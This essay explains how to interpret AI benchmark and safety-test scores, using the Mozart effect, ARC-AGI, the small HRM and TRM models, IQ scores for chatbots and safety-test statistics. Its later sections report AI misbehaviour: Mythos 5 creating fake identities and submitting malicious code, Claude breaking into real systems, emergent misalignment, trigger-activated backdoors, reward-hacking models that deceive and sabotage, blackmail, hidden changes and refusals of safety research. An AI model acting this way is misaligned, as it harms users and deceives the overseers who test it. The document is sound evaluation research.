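The comparison does not hold after the test, because the benefit of arousal fades, while a company can leave longer reasoning switched on for every user. If the extra reasoning helps with mathematics, code and legal questions, users get a more broadly capable product, even though the underlying model is the same. They also pay more and wait longer for answers.

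Some conditions are less useful. A map made of symbols helps only people who can describe their problem in that form. More support can also make results worse. GPT-5.6 Luna, a model related to Sol, did better at Craftax with a simple set-up than with the notes and guidance. *PuzzleCraft* notes that models sometimes do better on visual benchmarks when they answer directly than when they reason first. Anyone who claims that a model has improved should therefore name the settings, and the claim applies only to people who can use them.

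With AI, it is also harder to separate conditions from ability. Training can teach a model to reason for longer whenever it meets a problem, whereas solving paper-folding puzzles doesn't make a person permanently more alert. The model that learned Snake gave longer answers as it trained, and in *PuzzleCraft* the trained models did about as well as the original when they had to answer without reasoning. If the original model does just as well as the trained one when told to reason at length, training has mainly taught the habit of doing so, and that habit may be what carries over to other tasks.

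## The steps from an AI test result to a claim of general intelligence

Even when a gain is real and the test was fair, it takes several inferences to get from a score to a claim about intelligence. If a model solves 32 of 100 puzzles, people might conclude that it is good at puzzles of this kind, that it can reason, that it is generally intelligent, or that it will do useful work, but each of these conclusions needs its own evidence.

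Psychologists can examine these steps using the *argument-based* approach to validity, which Samuel Messick proposed and Michael Kane refined. Researchers write out every inference between the score and the final claim, with its assumptions, and look for evidence on each, rather than asking whether the test is valid in itself. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) explains that strong evidence for one inference can't make up for weak evidence for another.

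| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model solved 32 of these 100 puzzles | Correct scoring and a record of the settings |
| It would solve about a third of other puzzles of this type | A fair sample of such puzzles, with answers the model has never seen, and an error range |
| It can reason | Good results on other kinds of reasoning test, including some where memory doesn't help |
| It is generally intelligent | Good results across many different abilities |
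| It will do useful work | Results on a sample of the work itself, under normal working conditions |

Salaudeen and colleagues separate claims about *criteria*, which people can measure directly, from claims about *constructs*, which are abstract abilities that people have to infer. The share of puzzles a model solves and the share of legal memos it gets right are criteria, while reasoning and general intelligence are constructs. A claim about useful work, the last in the table, is therefore often easier to check than the two above it.

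Salaudeen and colleagues' main example is GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score supports the claim that a model can answer such questions if they cover the three subjects well and the model does equally well with other formats. To claim that the score predicts results on a PhD qualifying exam, researchers have to give models both tests and compare the results. To claim that it shows general reasoning, they also have to show that the score correlates with scores on other reasoning tests and that knowing a lot of science is not enough to score well on GPQA. Salaudeen and colleagues found that GPQA's original paper did not settle either broader claim.

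### How often designers provide the evidence

*Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity. This count is generous because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, which provide the most direct evidence about useful work.

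Only 16.0% used error ranges or statistical tests to compare models. Without these, readers can't tell whether the model with the higher score is actually better. If one model solves 32 of 100 puzzles and another solves 38, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Some benchmarks also sample their own task type badly. The review gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score would not predict how a model handles larger numbers.

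The review covers conference papers up to 2024, and benchmark design may have improved since. Two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate.

Raji, Bender and colleagues raised the problem in 2021, before most of these benchmarks existed. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, they objected that AI researchers treated success on a few influential benchmarks as progress towards flexible, general AI. They argued that those few benchmarks could not serve as the general measures researchers took them for.

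### Testing a network of predictions

A claim about reasoning is hard to test without a definition of reasoning. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends using a *nomological network*, an idea that the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced in 1955. A nomological network is a set of predictions about how an ability relates to particular tasks and to other abilities. Researchers write down the predictions before checking them against test results.

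For reasoning, the network might include tasks such as continuing a number sequence, solving a logic puzzle and planning several moves ahead. The network might also predict that models' reasoning scores correlate with their working memory scores but not with their emotional intelligence scores. If scores on a reasoning benchmark correlated strongly with emotional intelligence scores, the benchmark might be measuring something that both tests require, such as following instructions.

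Psychologists can rarely give the same people enough tests to check a rich network. Freiesleben points out that this is much easier with AI, because researchers can run more benchmarks on the same models.

When a prediction fails, it is hard to know whether the benchmark is bad or the theory behind the network is wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because AI researchers have only begun to validate their tests carefully. But his network comes from research on people, and there are signs that AI abilities have a different structure. Scores on almost all benchmarks rise together across models, so a prediction that two abilities are unrelated will probably fail even if both benchmarks are good.

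Reynolds reports that Ilić and Gignac found a strong general factor in their 591 models, but that the four narrower factors beneath it had no clear interpretation. The structure can also change quickly. Reynolds cites a preliminary analysis by Krakauer of four benchmarks, in which one dimension accounted for 92% of the differences between models in 2023 and 2024, but only 64% after models that reason at length arrived. A network that fits one year's models may therefore not fit the next year's.

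Freiesleben criticises Kane's approach for saying too little about what a word like "reasoning" means. Reynolds answers that a company can find out whether a score predicts performance at its own work without settling that question. Both have a point, because they address different claims. Anyone who says that a model reasons needs to explain what reasoning is, even if a law firm that only wants accurate memos can do without the explanation.

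### When two supported steps do not connect

Reynolds shows that researchers can support every step without supporting the final claim. This can happen even when two studies are both right, if the conclusion of one is not the starting point of the other.

He compares studies on five points: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome measured and the period covered. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it receives the relevant texts. In another study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in draft memos from an application that searches for texts itself. These results don't show that the reviewed memos are nearly always right, because neither study measured how often important cases were missing. If the application overlooks an important case in 20% of requests, and nothing in the draft reveals the gap, a fifth of the memos are defective.

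Similarly, companies advertised legal research tools as free of "hallucinations", or made-up information, because the tools draw on reliable databases. Reynolds cites a study by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries to two leading companies' tools.

The model being tested can change from one benchmark to the next without anyone noticing. *The Benchmark Trap* quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the team behind Llama 4 used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. Each score could then be correct even though no single model had produced them all.

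A chain can also give a wrong answer when two studies match on all five points. Suppose a weak and a strong system each write 100 memos. The weak system makes one error in each of 90 memos, the strong system makes one in each of 10, and reviewers catch 90 of the 100 errors. Applying that average catch rate to each system, we would expect 9 errors to remain in the weak system's memos and 1 in the strong system's. But perhaps the weak system mostly invents citations, which reviewers easily spot, while the strong one mostly leaves out cases. The reviewers might then catch 88 of the weak system's 90 errors and only 2 of the strong system's 10, leaving 2 errors in the weak system's memos and 8 in the strong system's. The average catch rate would be correct for the two systems combined but wrong for each one.

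A firm can skip these steps by testing a sample of its own work, which Reynolds calls *replacement*. The results are not evidence of general intelligence and may not even apply to similar work. In his invented example, lawyers review 200 memos on each of two employment law questions. A serious defect remains in 1 memo on one question and in 18 on the other.

### Small models built for ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI puzzles illustrate these steps well because systems with very different abilities can get similar scores. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The rule might be to mirror the picture and colour the largest shape red. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. As in the matrices subtest of the Stanford-Binet, the task is to find a visual pattern.

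In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) presented HRM, a network with only 27 million parameters. After training on about 1,000 examples, it solved 40.3% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the original version. Wang and colleagues compared this with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 21.2% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7, both far larger models. They attributed the result to a design inspired by the brain, in which one part of the network plans slowly while another works out details quickly.

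Posts about the HRM paper had over 4 million views and YouTube videos over 475,000, according to ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. ARC Prize then tested HRM on puzzles that it keeps off the internet. HRM solved 32% of 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, a result ARC Prize called impressive for such a small model, and 2% of 120 puzzles from the harder ARC-AGI-2. The paper *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) advises against treating scores below 5% on that version as meaningful.

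Chance or harder hidden puzzles could explain HRM's drop from about 40% to 32%, so the drop is not a sign of cheating. With 100 puzzles, the 95% confidence interval for the lower score runs from about 23% to 41%. But the lower score weakens the comparison with larger models. Their scores of 34.5% and 21.2% match those that *ARC-AGI-2* lists for the hidden puzzles, while HRM's 40.3% came from the public ones. On the hidden puzzles, HRM scored slightly lower than o3-mini and well below another OpenAI model, o3, which had already reached 53.0%.

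#### What produced the score

When HRM answers a puzzle, it receives only the new grid and a label that identifies the puzzle, without the puzzle's examples. It has to learn during training which rule belongs to which label, so the training data include the example pairs from the test puzzles, though not the answers. Before training, a program makes many versions of each example by rotating, flipping and recolouring it. During the test, HRM solves many versions of the new grid, and the program reverses the changes and picks the most common answer.

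ARC Prize changed one part of this process at a time. When it replaced the brain-inspired design with an ordinary network of the same size, the score came within about five points of the original. The score depended much more on a loop in which the network repeatedly improves its own answer. A single round of improvement added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score.

ARC Prize also trained HRM without the 560 puzzles that were not part of the test. The score fell from 41% to 31%, so practice on those puzzles contributed about 10 points. Most of the rest came from learning the test puzzles' own examples, which ARC Prize describes as "memorizing solutions". That phrase makes it sound worse than it is, because HRM had never seen the answers it needed to give, and people also study a puzzle's examples before they answer. The important difference is that HRM has to train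 on an unfamiliar puzzle's examples before it can attempt the puzzle, while a person can go straight on to it.

#### An even smaller model

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) replaced HRM's two parts with a single 7-million-parameter network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, higher than most large language models, with less than 0.01% of their parameters. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the work won first place in that year's paper awards.

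Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, examined a version of TRM that ARC Prize had used to check the result. It scored 40.0% by voting across 1,000 versions of each puzzle, but 29.25% with a single attempt. The model can improve its answer in several steps, but it reached 38.25% after the first, and the rest added only about two points.

When Roye-Azar and colleagues gave the model blank or incorrect labels, its score fell to zero. This confirms that the model can't solve a puzzle it has no label for, but it doesn't mean that the model had memorised the answers. If the model learns each puzzle's rule through its label, giving it a wrong label is like giving a person the final grid with the examples from another puzzle.

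#### How far the evidence reaches

HRM's results support a limited version of the claim about the task type, which is that HRM can solve roughly a third of new ARC-AGI-1 puzzles if it first trains on their examples.

HRM's results do not establish the next claim, that it can reason in general. Reynolds explains the problem using the philosopher Nelson Goodman's point that any set of observations fits rival generalisations that differ only on cases nobody has examined. HRM's score fits both "can work out unfamiliar rules" and "can learn a rule by training on examples of it". Testing the network on a thousand more puzzles in the same way would not distinguish between them. Giving it an unfamiliar puzzle without retraining would distinguish them, but HRM cannot attempt one.

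Wang and colleagues also used their method on hard Sudokus and large mazes, which is better evidence of generality. But the method may be general without any network it produces being general. Jolicoeur-Martineau's best network for Sudoku had 5 million parameters and the best one for ARC had 7 million, so they were different networks. A method that can train good solvers for both is useful, but neither solver can do the other's task.

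The same ARC score supports a broader prediction about a large language model than about TRM. A language model that scores 40% can usually also write programs and answer questions about law, because developers trained it on many kinds of task. We therefore need to know what kind of system produced a score to interpret it.

### Where the ARC tests stand now

AI systems can now solve most of these puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that AI performance on ARC-AGI-1 is already near the human level, and that an average worker recruited online solves 77% of its public test puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2, the winning score in the annual contest rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year, according to Faisal, and four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) names the winner as Yi-Chia Chen.

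This result was remarkable, especially at such a low cost. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes contest entries as purpose-built systems that may spend at most $50 on computing for 120 puzzles.

R&D World reports that every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions, when ARC Prize launched it in March 2026. Scores then rose quickly and depended heavily on the set-up. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a score of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, nearly four times the previous record. NVIDIA (2026) then reached 100% by placing the same model inside a larger system that manages its memory and tools.

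| System and set-up | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best at launch | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 inside NVIDIA's system | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra, keeping only its own notes | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, keeping its earlier reasoning | 99.9% |

In Reynolds's terms, NVIDIA tested a different object. Its result shows that people with access to NVIDIA's system can get much more out of Claude Opus 5, but not that the model itself became more intelligent between the two tests. A headline that gives only the model's name and the score of 100% hides this difference.

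ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, and that it wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games in its own compact notation. These findings are better evidence of reasoning than the score alone, because they concern how the model solved the games and show that the best scores don't come just from trying everything.

The Decoder's headline calls ARC-AGI-3 "the benchmark designed to measure real intelligence". If that were right, the score alone would settle whether a model has general intelligence. Developers usually offer more evidence than one score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduces its model as the world's most intelligent, but it also cites leading results in software engineering, science, mathematics and professional work. Together, these results are reasonable evidence that the model was more capable overall than its rivals at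 the time.

OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence partly by whether a system can do economically valuable work. An EconoTimes report on GPT-6 Astra (2026) points out that the ARC score does not show whether the model can do such work, and that OpenAI reported no result for the model on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks.

### IQ scores for chatbots

Some people give chatbots intelligence tests made for humans and report the results as IQs. This repeats the conversion problem in the 1993 Mozart letter and adds another difficulty, because the letter compared students with other people, while these IQs compare chatbots with people.

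Suppose a chatbot solves as many matrix puzzles as a person with an IQ of 130, on a scale with a standard deviation of 16. It has then done better on this test than about 97% of people. We would also expect a person with this score to be above average at most mental tasks, because people who are good at matrix puzzles tend to have good vocabularies and memories too. That expectation comes from data on people, and it may be wrong for a chatbot.

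Giving the chatbot a full battery does not solve the problem. Freiesleben mentions studies in which AI models did extremely well on reasoning and very badly on working memory. Imagine a chatbot that scores 148 in three of the Stanford-Binet's four areas and 52 in short-term memory. If any two areas have a correlation of 0.5 among people, its composite IQ is

100 + (48 + 48 + 48 − 48) / √10 = 130.

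A person who scores 124 in all four areas has the same IQ as the chatbot, because 24 points above 100 in each area also adds up to 96. But we could trust the person to remember a list of instructions that the chatbot would probably forget.

Such a profile is practically unknown among people. When two area scores have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 16 points, so a lead of 96 points is six standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, about one person in a billion would have a lead that large. The test's makers therefore had no reason to design the composite for such a profile.

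Adding up the scores also assumes that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Reynolds calls this *compensability* and notes that it depends on how people will use the score. It may be acceptable for a general ranking, but not for a job that depends on the weak ability.

Another problem, Freiesleben warns, is that the huge collections of text used to train language models may include questions from published intelligence tests. A model may then give a memorized answer to a question that a person has to work out. New questions would help with this, but norms based on human scores would still not apply to the model.

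Even the ranking of models on a human test can mislead. Reynolds cites research by Jung and colleagues, who gave language models psychological questionnaires made for people. On sexism and racism, the questionnaires ranked the models in the opposite order from their behavior in matched tasks. The result shows that researchers can't assume a human test measures the same thing in a model as in a person, though these were not intelligence tests. In 2025, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues argued that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests specifically for AI.

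That may go too far. Users often want comparisons with people, and a result such as "better than 97% of people on this matrices test" is clear and possibly useful. A separate result for each ability would be much more informative than a single IQ.

### The comparison with the Mozart effect

Public reports of the Mozart effect and of HRM left out some of the same qualifiers.

| Qualifier | Mozart experiment | HRM |
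|---|---|---|
| Task | Three spatial subtests, with a clear gain perhaps only on paper folding | Coloured-grid puzzles, Sudokus and mazes |
| Size | 3.56 points on a subtest, reported as 8 to 9 IQ points | 32% on hidden puzzles, against a headline figure of 41% |
| Who or what improved | 36 college students | A network trained for one kind of puzzle |
| Conditions | Immediately after music, compared with silence or a relaxation tape | After training on the examples of the same puzzles |
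| Duration | 10 to 15 minutes | Lasting, but only for puzzles it has trained on |
| General claim | Mozart raises intelligence | A step towards general-purpose reasoning |

Both teams also gave the wrong main cause for a real improvement in scores. Rauscher and her colleagues explained their result with a theory about firing patterns in the brain, and Wang and colleagues credited a design modelled on the brain. Later researchers found that Schubert worked about as well as Mozart, and that a standard network worked almost as well as HRM's.

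The Mozart effect and a gain in AI differ in how long they last. A student's improvement on paper-folding tasks lasts about fifteen minutes and fades with the mood that produced it, which is too short to be of much use in a career. A trained model keeps its gain until someone changes the model. A narrow gain in AI can therefore be valuable even if it never extends to anything else, because a program that reliably solves one kind of problem will still solve it next year.

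Checking a claim is also much easier with AI. Psychologists who wanted to repeat the Mozart experiment had to recruit new students, who differed from the original ones and got better with practice. ARC Prize tested HRM itself on 100 hidden puzzles in just over nine hours for $148.50, and could also replace one component at a time while leaving everything else unchanged.

Testing a general-purpose model on many other abilities is cheap. A company that announces a gain on one benchmark therefore has less excuse for leaving the others untested than Rauscher and her colleagues had in 1993. Cost is a bigger obstacle for tests of professional work, because experts may have to judge the results.

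### One claim rewritten

Wang and colleagues end their summary by describing HRM's potential as "a transformative advancement toward universal computation and general-purpose reasoning systems". A version that fits the evidence would be longer and less exciting:

A network with 27 million parameters solved 32 of 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles after training on the examples that came with them, close to the score of o3-mini, a much larger model. It solved about 2% of the harder ARC-AGI-2. The same method works for hard Sudokus and mazes. An ordinary network of the same size scores within about five points on ARC, so most of the success there comes from repeatedly improving the answer during training. The network has to train on each new puzzle's examples before attempting it, and these results do not show whether it can reason about anything else.

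## What a better score on a safety test shows about safety

A safety test can't show that a model will never do serious harm, because that claim covers every situation the model might meet and a test includes only some of them. A single serious failure can refute the claim, while a pass is evidence only about conditions like those in the test. By contrast, a company can show that a model can solve a hard puzzle by letting it solve one.

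When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, it reported that an automated assessment had found little misaligned behaviour, such as deception or helping users do harm. The level was similar to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran seven models on simulated corporate networks. Investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, a real website where programmers share their work. Anthropic called this behaviour severe.

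The July test refutes any claim that Mythos 5 never behaves dangerously. The first assessment may still have accurately measured how the model behaves in other scenarios. AISI tested Mythos 5 without its usual safety filters, so the result doesn't measure how often the released product would behave dangerously. A comparative claim, such as "safer than the previous version", can still be true after a serious failure if the previous version failed more often.

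### What 300 trials without a failure show

Suppose a model gets through 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^300. With a failure rate of 1%, this is 0.99^300, or 4.9%, so a model that fails that often would probably have failed at least once. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have a 5% chance:

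upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

where *n* is the number of trials. For 300 trials it is 0.99%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. But a model that fails once in a thousand uses has a 74% chance of passing all 300 trials. That failure rate may be acceptable if a failure is a rude answer, but not if a failure is working instructions for a weapon and the model has millions of users.

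One extra failure can change the decision. In Reynolds's hypothetical law firm, the lawyers accept an AI system only if the upper bound on the rate of serious defects is below 3%. One defect in 200 memos gives an upper bound of 2.35%, and two defects give 3.11%.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. If testers run 30 scenarios ten times each and the model does almost the same thing every time, they have little more evidence than 30 trials would give, and the bound is close to 9.5%. The bound also applies only to cases like those sampled. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports that models can be less safe in other languages than in English, a difference that testing only in English cannot reveal.

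The testers also have to notice every failure. UK AISI used an automated monitor to look for models that cheat on its tests, and warns that its counts are lower bounds because the monitor may miss some. If a monitor catches 80% of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after 300 trials with no detected failures rises from 0.99% to 1.24%.

Anthropic ran into this problem when it looked for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation but had connected it to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three incidents. That search missed a fourth because it left out a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. A second search covered about 481 million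 transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The second search is much stronger evidence, but its strength depends on how well the search works. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, and any incident it overlooked would not have been reviewed. It found all four known incidents, but by the same formula, that result is compatible with a search that misses up to 53% of such incidents.

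Refusals can also make a clean record look better than it is. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI lab. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models often refused to take part in the research. A model can't secretly sabotage a task it has refused, so if it refuses 100 of 300 tasks, only 200 trials are left and the upper bound rises to 1.5%.

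### Averages that hide danger

Most safety tests report an average over many prompts. Reynolds constructs three cases to show what an average can hide. In each case, the same 100 test items have scores before and after some change. We can think of the change as a model update and each score as the chance of a safe answer to one prompt.

| Case | What happens to the 100 prompts | Average change | Average size of the changes | Average fall among the worst ten |
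|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None changes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 50 rise by 0.20 and 50 fall by 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| C | None changes, but ten are very unsafe before and after | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average change is zero in all three cases. Reynolds separates A from B using *item instability*, which is the average size of the changes regardless of direction. If δ is the change on one prompt and there are *N* prompts,

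average change = Σδ / *N*, and item instability = Σ|δ| / *N*.

The last column is *worst-tail degradation*, the average drop among the 10% of prompts that worsened most. In case B, an update might make the model safer on questions about weapons and less safe on questions about self-harm. A company that reported only the average would say safety had not changed.

None of the three statistics distinguishes case A from case C, because they all measure change. In case C, ten prompts have an expected loss of 0.80, which here means an 80% chance of a harmful answer. If the other 90 prompts always get safe answers, the model's average safety score is 92%. That may describe the experience of ordinary users, who rarely type those ten prompts. But an attacker who finds them will use only those prompts and get a harmful answer 80% of the time.

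Changes on individual items can be large in practice too. Reynolds cites a study by Zhang and colleagues that added irrelevant text to ordinary benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons, the median net change was 0.7 percentage points, but the median item instability was 6.8 points. Some of that instability may come from random variation in the models' answers. Chance also makes the worst results look worse than they are if testers use the same trials to find the worst prompts and to measure them, so Reynolds suggests using half the trials for each.

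### Safety tests that measure capability

A safety score can rise because a model has become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave several dozen models capability scores based on the main dimension in their results on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability. In the table, a higher safety score always means safer behaviour.

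| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral rules | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, questions with enough information | Answering correctly despite stereotypes | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions about people | 0.33 |
| BBQ, questions with too little information | Not filling the gap with a stereotype | −0.37 |
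| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |

Pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA were at least as strongly correlated with capability as an ordinary capability test. A company could raise both scores by training a larger model and then advertise the rise as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing", whether or not the company intends to mislead anyone.

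An improvement on a safety test can still be useful when scores correlate highly with capability. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions misleads fewer users, whatever the reason. But with a high correlation, the better score is little evidence that the company's safety work achieved anything. A low correlation doesn't prove that the test is good, since random numbers would have a correlation of about zero with capability.

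Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge tend to rise with capability, while scores on tests of behavior may not. A model can know that flattery is dishonest and still flatter the user. They warn against relying on this distinction without measuring each test's correlation with capability. The models they tested are from 2024 or earlier, and companies have since changed how they train models, so the figures may be different now.

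Some tests have the opposite problem and give weak models better scores. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines tests for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. One of these tests, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Of the 18 models tested, Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score. It is a small model that also had one of the lowest scores on graduate-level science questions. It may have refused the harmful tasks or just been bad at them, and the published safety score does not distinguish between the two.

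On another test, R-Judge, models read records of what agents did and decide whether each was safe. Its main score, F1, combines two proportions: how many of the unsafe records the model flags (recall), and how many of the flagged records really are unsafe (precision). About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that answers "unsafe" every time therefore has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, which gives

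F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69.

The program beats five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested, although it can't tell a safe record from an unsafe one. Llama-3.1-8B, the safest model on AgentHarm, flagged 96% of the harmless records as unsafe. A developer who chose a model by its score on one of these tests might get one of the worst models on the other.

A direct way to find out what a safety score measures is to change a model's safety and see whether the score changes. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) compared ordinary models with versions whose tendency to refuse harmful requests had been removed, and small models with larger ones. The missing refusals showed up in ratings of how concerning the models' behaviour was, but some other ratings changed with model size and hardly at all with safety.

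### Is safety one ability?

Scores on capability tests tend to rise together, so a model's score on one helps predict its scores on the others. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) examined whether the same is true of safety tests in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores.

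A single factor accounted for 47% of the variance and fitted the data poorly. Three factors, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, accounted for 77%.

The first factor shows how a model can gain on one safety test while getting worse on another. Models score higher on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench when they refuse harmful requests, and scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.89. Models score higher on OR-Bench-Hard when they answer harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. Its correlations with the other two were between −0.67 and −0.77. A company could therefore raise its model's HarmBench score by making the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones.

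The names of the other two factors are less convincing. The truthfulness factor combines TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer, which was designed to test refusals. The contextual harm factor combines AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by searching the answers for particular strings of text instead of having another model judge them, so it may partly reflect the scoring method. This would not support the idea of a single safety ability, but it is a reason not to treat these three factors as the true parts of safety.

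Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, asked whether even the items within one benchmark measure a single ability. They began with four sets of harmful requests from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. On three, models passed 92% to 94% of the items on average, which left too little variation to analyse. On the fourth, HarmBench, 81 models passed an average of 67%.

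HarmBench has three types of request: direct harmful requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues hid some of the results and predicted them from the rest. A statistical model with a separate ability for each type predicted the hidden results better than any with one overall ability. The improvement was modest, as the best single-ability model gave the actual results a typical probability of 72%, and the three-ability model 77%.

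Copyright stood out the most, probably because a model can only reproduce a text that it memorised in training. It correlated at 0.45 and 0.60 with the other two abilities, which correlated at 0.79 with each other. After the researchers removed the copyright items, separating direct requests from those with context still improved the predictions slightly.

The single score also created apparent differences between companies. Among models with the same overall score, those from OpenAI and Anthropic differed on 13 items. When Stewart and colleagues matched the models separately on each type of request, the number fell to one. This doesn't prove that the companies' models are alike, because the matching could have hidden real differences.

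*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* reached the opposite conclusion about MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages. One dimension dominated the results, and the researchers concluded that models refuse different kinds of harm mainly through a shared mechanism. The studies conflict less than they seem to, because MultiJail tests only refusals, and the other two studies also found that refusals of different harmful requests are closely related. Wang and colleagues likewise found that, after adjusting for knowledge, AgentHarm scores had a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to get around a model's safety training.

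A good score on one refusal test is therefore decent evidence that a model will refuse other plainly harmful requests, but poor evidence about whether it is truthful, whether it refuses harmless requests, or how it behaves as an agent when nobody has asked it to do harm.

### How far training spreads

Training a model to behave differently in one situation can also change how it behaves in others. For example, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security holes and did not warn the user. The model then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model did not.

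The model did not develop the wider problem when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause it. The model trained on the first set of examples seems to have learned a general tendency to harm users, rather than just a bad coding habit. This transfer is much wider than most of what researchers have found when they train models on puzzles or mathematics.

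Betley and colleagues also trained a version to write insecure code only when a certain trigger appeared in the request. It gave harmful answers to other questions only when the trigger was present. A tester who didn't know the trigger could run three million trials without finding the harmful behavior.

Good behaviour can spread too. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers found that training such a model on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored its normal behaviour. But safety training doesn't always carry over to situations unlike those in the training. In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also deceived people and attempted sabotage. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made them behave well on chat-style tests, but they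 still misbehaved when working as agents. More varied safety training was one remedy that worked.

If the researchers had used only the chat-style tests, they would have concluded they had fixed the problem. A test that resembles the safety training is therefore the most likely to give a reassuring result and the least useful for finding out whether the training carried over.

The same caution applies to Anthropic's blackmail tests, in which models in fictional companies could threaten people to protect their own goals. Anthropic reports substantial progress on the original tests, but its researchers have also described agents that altered records, hid a change to a program or mislabelled a transcript. A model that has learned not to blackmail might still do these things, so each needs its own test.

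### What the newest models' scores support

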